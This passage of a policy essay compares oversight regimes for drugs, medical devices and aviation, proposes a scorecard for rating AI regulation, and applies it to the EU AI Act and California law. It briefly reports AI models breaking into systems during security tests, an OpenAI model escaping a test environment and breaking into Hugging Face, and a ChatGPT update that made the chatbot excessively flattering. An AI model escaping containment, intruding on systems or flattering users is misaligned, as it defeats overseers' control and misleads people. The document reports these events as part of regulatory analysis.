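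Monitoring of medical devices has been much less reliable. In 1986, Congress's auditors found that fewer than 1 in 100 device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that serious problems were less likely to reach it than minor ones. Congress then required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but the FDA still warns that its public database, MAUDE, is incomplete. The agency also let some manufacturers send reports to a separate database that the public couldn't see. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that MAUDE had received 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 had gone into the other database. The FDA ended the arrangement and published the reports.

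Under-reporting can make a staged release almost useless. In the earlier example, the company stopped after about four injuries on average. If it hears about only 1 injury in 100, it will usually complete the first three stages without learning of any, and the average number of injuries before it stops rises to more than 1,600.

Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people used the product safely. The FDA's Sentinel system partly solves this for drugs by searching the records of insurers and health systems, which include patients who had no problems. The agency can then compare how often a problem occurs with different drugs, without waiting for a doctor to suspect a connection and report it.

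### Devices that drift from the original

Monitoring matters most for products that reached the market with little new evidence. When the FDA clears a device as substantially equivalent to an older one, it may have cleared the older one for the same reason. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain, from DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

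Small differences can add up even if no single comparison is badly wrong. Suppose examiners can't detect a 5 per cent rise in a device's failure rate. If each new version is 5 per cent worse than the last, the twentieth will fail 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times as often as the original. Examiners could catch this by comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

A chain of clearances can also continue after its first device is recalled. Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a mesh for treating incontinence, in 1999. By then another company had used it as the comparison for its own mesh, which later served as the comparison for others. When a product is recalled, the regulator should therefore re-examine every product whose clearance relied on it.

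AI developers are also tempted to compare each model only with the one before. If a developer argues that a new model needs no extra safeguards because it is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of such arguments could justify a very large increase in capability with no extra safeguards.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

Software adds another problem, because its maker may want to change it every few weeks. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, explain that all the medical AI the FDA had authorised by then was "locked", meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and didn't change with use. A change would probably need another review, so companies had a reason not to improve their products, especially since applying for an update could draw attention to a fault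 in the current version.

In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. Under the agency's 2024 guidance for AI, the company describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if they pass the agreed tests, but anything outside the plan still needs review.

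Such plans depend on choosing the right tests. Gerke and colleagues discuss software that warns doctors when a patient is about to become unstable. Suppose an update gives the warning 15 minutes earlier, with the same accuracy and no more false alarms. The update would pass a purely statistical test, but if the patient still looks well when the alarm sounds, doctors may start to distrust and ignore the alarms. The agreed test would therefore need to include doctors using the new version.

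OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. Staging the release didn't help because the trial measured whether users were pleased, and people like being flattered. OpenAI could at least undo the change quickly, and it began withdrawing the update within days.

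A change plan for frontier models could allow routine fixes after a standard set of tests and require a full review for changes, such as connecting the model to new tools, that might add dangerous abilities. The set of tests should grow whenever an incident exposes a gap in it.

### Learning from near misses

Waiting for accidents is an unacceptable way to learn about the most severe harms, but regulators can learn from near misses, which are more common and do less damage. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

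The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to the space agency NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. NASA runs the system because pilots were unlikely to confide in the FAA, which can take away their licences. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Like Denmark's protection for controllers, this gives up some punishment in exchange for information. The system has received more than two million reports.

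If there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, a regulator that counts near misses has about 1,000 times as many events to learn from. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, from a study of safety rules for high-hazard industries, recommends tracking near misses where regulators can't easily see how their rules affect catastrophic risk. It cautions that near misses may not be related closely enough to disasters to be a basis for enforceable limits. A limit on reported near misses would also encourage companies to stop reporting them.

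Collecting reports achieves little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found in existing records 15,214 occasions since October 2021 on which a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA closed the helicopter route only after the collision. A regulator can make such inaction less likely by deciding in advance what number or type of near miss will trigger a review and who will be accountable for the result.

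### Linking AI use to its effects

General-purpose AI models need monitoring even more than drugs do, because people use them in ways that no tester foresaw. There is also less time to monitor each model. The FDA typically took 4.2 years to act on a drug, and in that time a developer whose models last 10 to 15 months would replace them three to five times. Regulators therefore have to apply what they learn from one model to the testing of the next.

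*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes linking three types of information that different organisations hold. Companies that host models know how much each industry uses them. Companies that build applications know what people use them for. Information about incidents and wider effects comes from users, victims, surveys and public statistics.

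Regulators need usage data to compare error rates across settings. Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports of serious errors by an AI model in law firms and 20 in hospitals. If law firms used the model a million times and hospitals used it 10,000 times, the reported error rate was 1 in 20,000 for law firms and 1 in 500 for hospitals. Regulators can also use this data to find shared weaknesses. For example, if many employers screen job applicants with the same model, one bias can shut the same people out of jobs at all of them.

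Stein and his co-authors want governments to begin with incident reports, request specific figures from companies, hire people to analyse them, and support technical aids such as identifiers for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). They recognise that users expect privacy, that companies don't want competitors to see where demand is growing, and that reports of misuse could teach criminals new methods.

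Developers have since built some of the parts. In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system in which an AI model summarises conversations without personal details and groups similar ones, so that analysts can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. Anthropic used it to find a network of spam-producing accounts whose conversations had looked harmless individually. Anthropic has since published figures on use by occupation and region, and in 2025 OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. The same year, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common format for reporting AI incidents. Some AI laws now require developers to report serious incidents.

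These efforts show that privacy concerns can be managed, at least for broad patterns. But the companies choose which usage figures to publish and how to define the categories, and a regulator can't calculate an error rate unless the incident reports use the same categories. The simplest improvement would be to require both the usage figures and the incident reports to include the model version, the application and the industry. Anthropic's search of its transcripts after its security incidents shows what a developer can do with such records. An outside examiner would need access to the same records to check the result.

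Monitoring after release works poorly once a model's weights are public. A cloud company that hosts the model may still have usage data, but people who run it on their own computers don't report their use to anyone. Regulators would learn about misuse mainly from its victims. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore first offer the model on its own servers for long enough to learn how people use it, while it can still decide not to publish.

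## How to score a regime

Governments often have to choose between regimes with different strengths, such as one that reviews products thoroughly before release but hardly monitors them afterwards, and another that does the reverse. A scorecard is a table that rates regimes on stated features by stated rules. With one, people can compare such options and see exactly where they disagree with each other. Two research groups have built something similar with AI in mind, and the problems they ran into help show what rules a scorecard needs.

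### Scales with a better end

*Safe before sale*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares the FDA's regime with the oversight of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on several scales. The Institute took the scales from research on regulation and auditing, and placed GPT-4 on them using interviews and OpenAI's own report on the model's safety. The enforcement scale, for example, runs from customers' purchase decisions on the left to fines, bans or prosecution on the right. The Institute argues that positions further to the right suit complex, novel technologies whose risks may be severe and are hard to measure. It found that GPT-4's oversight lagged behind the FDA's on every scale.

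A regime that is ahead on every scale wins no matter how much weight each scale gets. The Institute therefore never had to decide how much independence is worth compared with access, which is one of the hardest questions in scoring. But its conclusion holds only if moving right is an improvement on every scale.

For some features, the best position on the scale is short of the end. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a regulator can produce much of the safety evidence on its own, as international nuclear inspectors do, only if the industry isn't complex. AI is complex, so the best regime for it would have the regulator produce less than the maximum amount of evidence. The AI Now Institute has similar doubts about requiring approval for base models. The Ada Lovelace Institute also counts "balancing innovation with efficacy and safety" among the FDA's strengths, and a regulator can err on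 either side of that balance.

A scale can show how strict a regime is, but whether stricter is better depends on the technology. A scorecard therefore needs a target for each feature as well as a score. For chairs, the target for review before release might be zero. A regime that exceeds a target should get no extra credit, and any harm from the excess should be counted among the regime's drawbacks.

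Sanctions are especially hard to rank on one scale because they do different things. A regulator facing an immediate danger would rank suspension as the strongest, but would rank prosecution higher if the problem were managers who lie to examiners.

Pressure from customers isn't always at the weak end of the scale either. If a company with a turnover of $20 billion loses a tenth of its sales, it loses $2 billion a year, more than three times the largest fine under a 3 per cent cap. Most regimes also combine several sanctions. The maker of a faulty device can lose customers, face lawsuits and have its sales halted all at once, so no single position on the scale describes the sanctions it faces.

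When scoring sanctions, it is more useful to ask whether the state can stop a dangerous activity in time and whether a company that breaks the rules loses more than it gains.

### Counting words, doctorates and fines

Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted a systematic way to find regulators that AI policymakers could learn from. Earlier researchers had mostly chosen their examples by intuition. The IAPS team instead chose six variables and measured each one across US federal agencies using things anyone can count.

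| Variable | What they counted | Highest agency |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of regulation | Words such as "shall" and "must" in the agency's rules | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Expertise | Share of staff with a doctorate | National Science Foundation, 37% |
| Enforcement | Large fines on big companies since 2000 | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Risk assessment | Terms such as "risk analysis" | Federal Reserve, 1,165 uses |
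| Uncertainty | Terms such as "sensitivity analysis" and "Monte Carlo" | EPA, 94 uses |
| Tail risk, meaning unlikely disasters | Terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "black swan" | Discarded |

For the last three variables, they asked regulation experts which search terms fit, then searched the whole Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US federal rules. They rescaled each of the five variables they kept from 0 for the lowest agency to 1 for the highest, then averaged each agency's scores.

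The EPA came first, scoring in at least the 95th percentile on all five variables. The Federal Reserve and the SEC came next. Several other financial regulators also scored highly, as did the nuclear regulator and the office that licenses commercial space launches. Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer the list as a source of case studies, not as a ranking of how good the agencies are, and it works reasonably well as that. It is less suited to use as a scorecard, because some of the counts don't measure what they were meant to.

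For example, the database behind the enforcement variable includes fines but leaves out orders to stop selling a product, which the FDA generally uses instead. An agency that halts sales within days can therefore look weaker than one that lets sales continue and collects a penalty years later. An agency that deterred every violation would have no fines at all. The study also counted only companies that are in the S&P 500 today, so any penalty that helped push a company out of the index is missing from the agency's record.

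The researchers checked their results by asking five specialists which agencies stood out. Three named the Department of Transportation as a strong enforcer, but it ranked only in the 36th percentile for fines.

The FDA scored 0 on uncertainty because its regulations contained none of the search terms, yet two of the five specialists named it as an agency that handles uncertainty particularly well. Much of the FDA's work is reducing uncertainty, mainly by requiring controlled trials. The search list favoured the vocabulary of engineers and financial modellers and had no terms for trials or control groups. Three of the specialists also warned that the wording of an agency's formal rules is a poor guide to what its staff do every day.

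Anderson-Samways and colleagues rightly discarded the count for tail risk. Two experts judged whether each proposed term referred to unlikely disasters, and they agreed on only 46 per cent of the terms, close to the 50 per cent expected if both had guessed at random. The specialists also disagreed about tail risk. Two said that no US agency explicitly tries to deal with such risks, while others named the EPA, the nuclear regulator or the Department of Homeland Security.

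Dropping a bad measure was honest, but it means the overall ranking omits the kind of risk that matters most for a potentially catastrophic technology. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that ignoring what is hard to measure may lead to bad policy. A scorecard should keep hard-to-measure features in the table and mark them as unknown.

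### How percentile ranks hide gaps

The IAPS study reports most of its results as percentiles, which are easy to read but don't show how far apart the agencies are. Overall, the EPA and the Federal Reserve are both in the 100th percentile after rounding. On a scale from 0 to 1, the EPA scores 1 and the Federal Reserve 0.54. The average agency scores 0.03.

Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation reached the 95th percentile on uncertainty with seven uses of the search terms, while the FDA, with none, ranked at the bottom. Seven phrases in many volumes of rules are too few to justify that gap.

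Another defect of ranks is that they depend on what else is being compared. In an example from the OECD handbook, seven indicators each rank four countries. A country gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third.

| Country | Points with all four | Points without D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 7 |
| C | 11 | 8 |
| D | 6 | – |

Country A ranks first and D ranks last. Removing D from the comparison reverses the order of the other three, although nothing about them has changed.

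Scaling from the lowest to the highest score preserves the relative distances between scores, but it also depends on which bodies are compared. The top of the IAPS scale for expertise is the 37 per cent at the National Science Foundation, which awards research grants and isn't a regulator. The EPA's 13 per cent looks low by comparison.

Fixed descriptions of each score avoid these problems. If a 3 for access means that examiners can see the raw data, a regime that allows this scores a 3 whatever other countries do.

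### Anchors for the six features

An anchor is a description of what earns a particular score. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) uses ordered anchors to compare the policies of seven countries and the European Union. It ties every score to the legal provision that supports it, so a reader who disagrees can look it up. It also scores a country's whole set of laws, standards and guidance, because the country's best-known law may depend on budgets and rules found elsewhere.

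The anchors below run from 0 to 4 and describe strictness. Sanctions have two rows, one for each of the two questions above.

| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of review | Only after harm | After release, on a schedule | Before release, but the company may release without waiting for the result | Approval gate before release | Approval gate before release, plus a check during development |
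| Burden of proof | Victims must show harm | Regulator must show danger from its own evidence | Regulator must show danger, but developers must hand over their tests | Developer must show safety for listed dangers | Developer must show safety overall, and gaps in the evidence count against it |
| Independence of examiners | No examination | First-party review | Second-party review | Third-party review or the regulator's own staff | As for 3, and another examiner repeats a random sample |
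| Access to information | Whatever the developer publishes | A required summary | Full test reports and use of the product | Raw data and the product's internals | As for 3, plus records, staff and premises |
| Sanctions: cost of a violation | Lost customers only | Less than the company gains | At least the gain, if the state catches it | More than the gain, even allowing for the chance of escape | As for 3, and managers who deceive examiners face prosecution |
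| Sanctions: power to stop | None | After proof of harm | After proof of danger | On reasonable suspicion, within months | On reasonable suspicion, within days |
| Monitoring and revision | None | Voluntary incident reports | Compulsory incident reports | As for 2, plus usage data and outside checks | As for 3, and set triggers start a review of the rules |

The cost of a violation includes every cost to the company, so a two-year shutdown counts even if the fine is small. This corrects the IAPS study's problem with agencies that halt sales. The score for sanctions is the lower of the two scores, because a state needs to be able both to stop violations and to deter them. It can't stop violations it doesn't know about, and punishment comes too late to prevent an irreversible harm.

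Other people could draw these lines differently, but any set of anchors should describe facts that a stranger could check. For example, an anchor should specify who chose and paid the auditor, which can be checked in the auditor's contract, rather than "strong independence", which raters could interpret differently. Raters also shouldn't reward paperwork alone. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), which scored written answers about managing AI risks, told its scorer not to give credit for polish, length or confidence, or for governance documents by themselves.

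The steps on the scale are in order but aren't equal in size. The old audits in Gujarat would score 2 for independence and the new ones 4, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came with each step.

### Powers on paper and powers in use

Prabhakar and colleagues assess policies as written, not how well governments enforce them. That limit is sensible for laws that are only a year or two old. For older regimes, raters can score each feature twice, once for what the rules allow and once for what officials do.

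A regime's written rules can differ greatly from its practice. The FDA's rules exclude advisers with conflicts of interest from its expert committees. But about a quarter of the members had such conflicts over a five-year period, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the agency regularly waived the rule because it needed their expertise. A rater who read only the rule would score the FDA too high for independence.

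How often officials use a power when it is called for is a better measure than how often they use it overall, because an unused power may be working as a threat. By this measure, Gujarat's pollution board would score well against extreme polluters and badly against the rest, although on paper it had the same power to close a factory in both groups.

If a regulator has had no occasion to use a power, raters should leave the score for use blank. A new regulator that has never revoked a licence may be timid, or its companies may have behaved well. Raters should also leave a score blank when they can't read the evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assessed AI governance on six dimensions, left out China because its author couldn't read the regulations in Chinese, which is better than guessing a score from English summaries.

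A scorecard should also give the date of its evidence, because regimes change. It should leave out powers that haven't taken effect, or list them separately, since a law passed last year may not yet apply.

### Two raters and a range

Even with good anchors, one rater's mistakes and loyalties can shape the whole table, so at least two people should score each regime without seeing each other's results. *Beyond Training* (2026) shows how to do this with very little money. Its author rated how close seven methods of governing AI models were to being usable, then sealed the ratings before looking at a second rater's. The second rater had a description of each method but had not seen the paper or the author's ratings of those methods. When unsure between two neighbouring scores, both raters had to choose the more cautious one, which for an oversight regime would be the lower.

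Prabhakar and colleagues' method measures agreement before the raters discuss their scores, since afterwards the more confident person may have persuaded the other. The simplest measure is the share of scores on which they agree, but two raters who both give nearly everything a 3 will agree often even if neither has read the evidence. Statisticians therefore compare the observed agreement *A*ₒ with the agreement *A*ₑ that chance would produce:

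agreement beyond chance = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ)/(1 − *A*ₑ).

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

This formula can mislead when nearly all the ratings are the same. Suppose two experts each accept 19 of 20 search terms but reject different ones. They agree on 18, or 90 per cent. Two people who each accepted 95 per cent of terms at random would agree on 90.5 per cent (0.95² + 0.05²) on average. The formula therefore gives the experts about −0.05, close to the zero expected from random ratings.

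This problem arose in the IAPS study with its terms for risk assessment. The experts agreed on 88 per cent of their judgements, but Krippendorff's alpha, a common coefficient, was −0.05. Gwet's AC1, which suits lopsided ratings better, was 0.86. The tail-risk terms scored below zero on both coefficients, so the experts did disagree about those terms. A scorecard should report the plain percentage as well as any coefficient.

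A single regime has only seven rows, too few to estimate agreement reliably. Scoring ten regimes gives 70 pairs of ratings. Raters should also score one feature across all the regimes before starting the next. Otherwise a good impression of a regime's approval process may raise its scores on other features, which psychologists call a halo effect. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends checking for this by looking for suspiciously similar scores on unrelated features. Its own panel hadn't kept the individual ratings, so nobody could calculate how far the raters agreed.

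When raters still disagree after discussing the evidence, the table should show both scores. A 2 and a 4 for access might become "2–4", with a note explaining the disagreement. If nobody knows, the range is 0–4. Averaging the two ratings to 3 would give a score that neither rater believes and hide the need for more evidence. Large projects can also use a statistical model to estimate how much raters disagree, as V-Dem does with expert ratings on hundreds of indicators of democracy around the world.

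Raters can agree and still be wrong, because they may have relied on the same misleading document. GPT-4's placement on the Ada Lovelace scales, for example, rested partly on OpenAI's own report. At least one rater should look for evidence from people outside the companies and the regulator. The people who write the anchors should also be independent. In a later study of other sectors, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that regulated companies not lead the development of the measures used to judge them, because they could make those measures easy to pass.

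### Keeping costs separate

The six features don't cover a regime's costs, which are easier to judge in a separate table, in their own units. If low cost were a seventh feature, a regime that did nothing would earn full marks for it, and a regime could make up for a missing safeguard by being cheap.

| Cost | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Typical time from a complete application to a decision | A fast average can hide a few very long waits |
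| Expense | The regulator's budget and companies' spending on compliance | Companies would do some of the testing anyway |
| Market concentration | Number of companies able to apply, and the share of the largest | The market may have been concentrated already |

Delay needs a comparison with the product's life, since six months matters far more for an AI model than for a drug.

The Ada Lovelace Institute gives some figures for what regulation costs. The FDA had a budget of $8 billion in 2023 and about 18,000 staff, though it oversees food and cosmetics as well as medicines. Britain's nuclear regulator had about 700 staff and a budget of £90 million, and its civil aviation regulator had over 1,000 staff and a budget of £140 million. Companies' own costs can be larger. A drug trial with several stages can cost tens of millions of dollars, which the Institute sees as one reason a few large corporations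 dominate some markets and charge high prices.

Market concentration is partly a safety matter, since a regulator can watch five companies more closely than 500. But five companies can more easily agree on what to ask the regulator for, and customers have fewer alternatives if one of them proves unsafe. A scorer can record concentration as a drawback and note these effects without deciding in advance which matters more.

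Listing costs in a separate table makes some choices easy. Suppose regime X scores 3.0 and delays products by six months, Y scores 2.9 and delays them by two months, and Z scores 2.5 and delays them by four months. If their other costs are equal, nobody should choose Z, because Y is both stricter and faster. Elected politicians should decide whether X's extra tenth of a point over Y is worth four more months of delay. Combining scores and costs into a single number would hide that decision in the weighting.

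### What a weight means

To turn six scores into one, a scorer usually gives each feature a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates the average, Σ*wᵢsᵢ*. The OECD handbook points out that weights in an average set the rate at which a gain on one feature offsets a loss on another, although most people choose them to express how important each feature is. If sanctions have a weight of 0.2 and access has 0.1, a two-point gain on access offsets a one-point loss on sanctions. A scorer who finds that trade unacceptable shouldn't use an average, whatever the weights.

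One way to choose weights is to give each member of a panel 100 points to divide among the features. According to the handbook, this works for up to about 10 or 12 items. Another way is to have each member compare every pair of features and say which matters more, and by how much. Six features make 15 pairs, enough to reveal contradictions in a person's answers. The handbook calls all weights value judgements, including equal weights, which treat every feature as equally important.

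Different weights can change the result a great deal. In the handbook's main example, an index of countries' technological achievement, South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights. It ranked second when the weights came from experts comparing pairs of indicators, because almost half the total weight then went to technology exports and university enrolment, where Korea was strong.

Weighting the criteria equally can also count the same thing twice. An approval gate usually places the burden of proof on the developer, so a regime that scores highly on timing will usually score highly on burden of proof too. Equal weights can therefore favor a regime with strict entry and weak monitoring over one that does the opposite.

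| Feature | Strict entry | Close watch |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of review | 4 | 1 |
| Burden of proof | 4 | 1 |
| Independence of examiners | 2 | 3 |
| Access to information | 3 | 4 |
| Sanctions | 3 | 3 |
| Monitoring and revision | 1 | 4 |
| Average of six | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| Average if timing and burden count as one | 2.60 | 3.00 |

The regime with strict entry ranks first only when timing and burden of proof are scored as separate features. Separating them can be justified, because a law can require review before release and still leave the regulator to prove the danger. But doing so favours approval regimes, so a scorer who separates them should check whether the winner depends on that choice.

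Scorers should publish their weights before they fill in the scores. Anyone who chooses the weights afterwards can pick which regime wins, just as a drug company could make its drug look effective by choosing which outcome to measure after seeing the trial results.

### Averages, zeros and weak links

Suppose a law requires independent examiners, who have full access, to approve every product before release. It also makes developers prove their products are safe and provides for excellent monitoring. But it sets no penalty for releasing a product without approval, and nobody has the power to stop such a release. In the order of the table above, this regime scores 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 4. Another regime scores 3 on everything.

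| Way of combining | No sanctions | All 3s |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 3.00 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3.00 |

Averaging the six scores favors a law that companies can ignore. The geometric mean multiplies the six scores together and takes the sixth root, so a single 0 makes the whole result 0. Using the lowest score as the result has the same effect here.

The geometric mean also penalizes partial weaknesses. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four indicators. Both average 6, but the first has a geometric mean of only 2.14. Raising one of its 1s to a 2 would improve its geometric mean by 19 per cent, while a one-point gain would improve the balanced country's by 4 per cent. A government that wanted a better score would therefore have good reason to work on the weakest feature of its regime.

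A non-compensatory rule, under which strength on one feature can't make up for failure on another, is right when each feature needs the others to have any effect. If examiners find 90 per cent of dangerous products and companies obey half the orders to withdraw them, the regime stops 45 per cent. If companies obey none, it stops none, however good the examiners are. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* takes the lowest of four scores for this reason, since advice on managing AI risk achieves little if, for instance, it never reaches anyone with authority to act.

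An average is more reasonable when one safeguard can make up for another's weakness. Suppose review before release catches 50 per cent of dangerous products, and monitoring catches 80 per cent of the rest in time to recall them. Together they catch 90 per cent, so good monitoring largely makes up for poor review. But if the harm is irreversible on release, monitoring catches nothing in time and the total falls to 50 per cent. The same two safeguards can therefore compensate for each other in a regime for kitchen appliances but not in one for engineered viruses.

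Under a non-compensatory rule, however, one wrong score can decide the result. In the IAPS study, the FDA scored 0 for uncertainty but still reached the 97th percentile overall. That 0 depended on a list of search terms, and under a geometric mean it would have made the FDA's total 0. Before letting a 0 decide the result, a scorer has to be sure that the regime lacks the feature being scored and that evidence of it isn't just missing.

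The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. If the same anchors were numbered from 1 to 5, the regime without sanctions would score 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 5, for a geometric mean of 3.82, compared with 4 for its rival. A hopeless regime would look almost as good as a sound one, even though only the numbering had changed. Using the lowest score avoids this problem, but it ignores improvements to any feature but the weakest.

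A practical compromise is to set a minimum score for each feature that nothing else in the regime can replace, reject regimes that fall below any minimum, and rank the rest by their average scores. A minimum of 2 for sanctions would rule out the law that companies can ignore, whatever its average. Setting a minimum also takes judgement, but a minimum is easier to debate than a weight because people can argue about whether a regime that fits the description of that score would work at all.

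### Testing whether the ranking survives

Each of these choices could have been made differently, so the last step is to vary them and see whether the ranking changes. The OECD handbook recommends trying different weights and different methods of rescaling and combining the scores, and leaving out one indicator at a time.

The IAPS figures show how informative the last of these can be. The following results are its averages for the three leading agencies, recalculated with the lowest value on each variable treated as zero.

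| Variable left out | EPA | Federal Reserve | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Intensity of regulation | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Expertise | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Enforcement | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Risk assessment | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Uncertainty | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The EPA stays first every time, but the SEC overtakes the Federal Reserve for second place if either expertise or risk assessment is left out. A fair summary would put the EPA first and the other two tied for second.

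Disagreements between raters need the same treatment. If two raters differ by one point on two of six equally weighted features, their averages for the regime can differ by as much as a third of a point. A regime with a range of 2.8 to 3.2 is not clearly better than one with a range of 2.7 to 3.0. Comparing the raters' rankings can still help, because a strict rater and a lenient one may give different scores but put the regimes in the same order.

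A ranking that passes all these tests can still be wrong. The EPA's lead doesn't depend on any one of the five variables, but all five are counts, and none measures whether the air got cleaner. The handbook states that robustness alone doesn't make an index sensible, and advises comparing the index with something known that it ought to predict.

A scoring method can be tested on oversight regimes whose effects have been measured, such as Gujarat's audits before and after the reform, by checking whether higher scores went with better results. Raters should score the regimes without knowing the results, which is hard with famous cases. This test works only for harms common enough to count. For disasters that have never happened, a scorer can check each step of oversight separately, for example by planting flaws to see whether examiners find them, or by running a drill to time how quickly a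 regulator can halt a product.

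## How current AI oversight compares

In early December 2026, frontier AI developers were subject to the European Union's AI Act, a California law and China's filing rules. Six companies had also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January 2027, and members of Congress were working on several bills. All of these can be compared on one scorecard, with the FDA's approval of Class III devices as the benchmark.

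The scores are only an illustration. They come from one rater, so nobody has measured agreement between raters. A rule that falls between two anchors gets the lower score, and a range means a relevant fact is unsettled or unpublished.

The FDA scores 4 for timing, because a maker needs permission for both the trial and the sale, and 4 for burden of proof, because gaps in the evidence count against the maker. Its own staff do the review (3) and can inspect factories and trial records (4). It can order a maker to stop distributing a device immediately if it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm (4). It is less clear that violators lose more than they gain, given their chance of getting away with it (2–4). Monitoring scores 2, because many of the serious-injury reports that makers must file never arrive.

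### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

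Developers don't need approval to release a model, so the Act scores 2 for timing. It also scores 2 for burden of proof. Developers must document their tests and hand over the results on request, but a model stays on the market unless the Commission finds a reason to act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It therefore scores 3 for both independence and access. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it can order measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern". That standard is higher than reasonable suspicion, so the power to stop scores 2.

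The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large developer could gain more than that from some violations. Losing the European market would cost it far more, but the Commission has never imposed that penalty on an AI developer, so the cost of a violation scores 1–2.

The first test of these powers may come from break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models broke in during security tests, while OpenAI's escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

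*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt the Act covers the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing at the time. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has little power over one of the most serious dangers, which is that a model escapes or is stolen before release.

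### California, New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's came first, and the other two states borrowed heavily from it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that one incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. To qualify, the incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a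 model evading control.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Outside audit | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Every year, by an auditor the developer retains |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
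| Who can seek it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

A California developer must publish a report on each new model before or at release, including a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may release the model without waiting for anyone to read the report, so the law scores 2 for timing. The law scores 1 for access because the state receives summaries instead of full tests. It also scores 1 for independence because the framework has to describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the developer doesn't have to use any.

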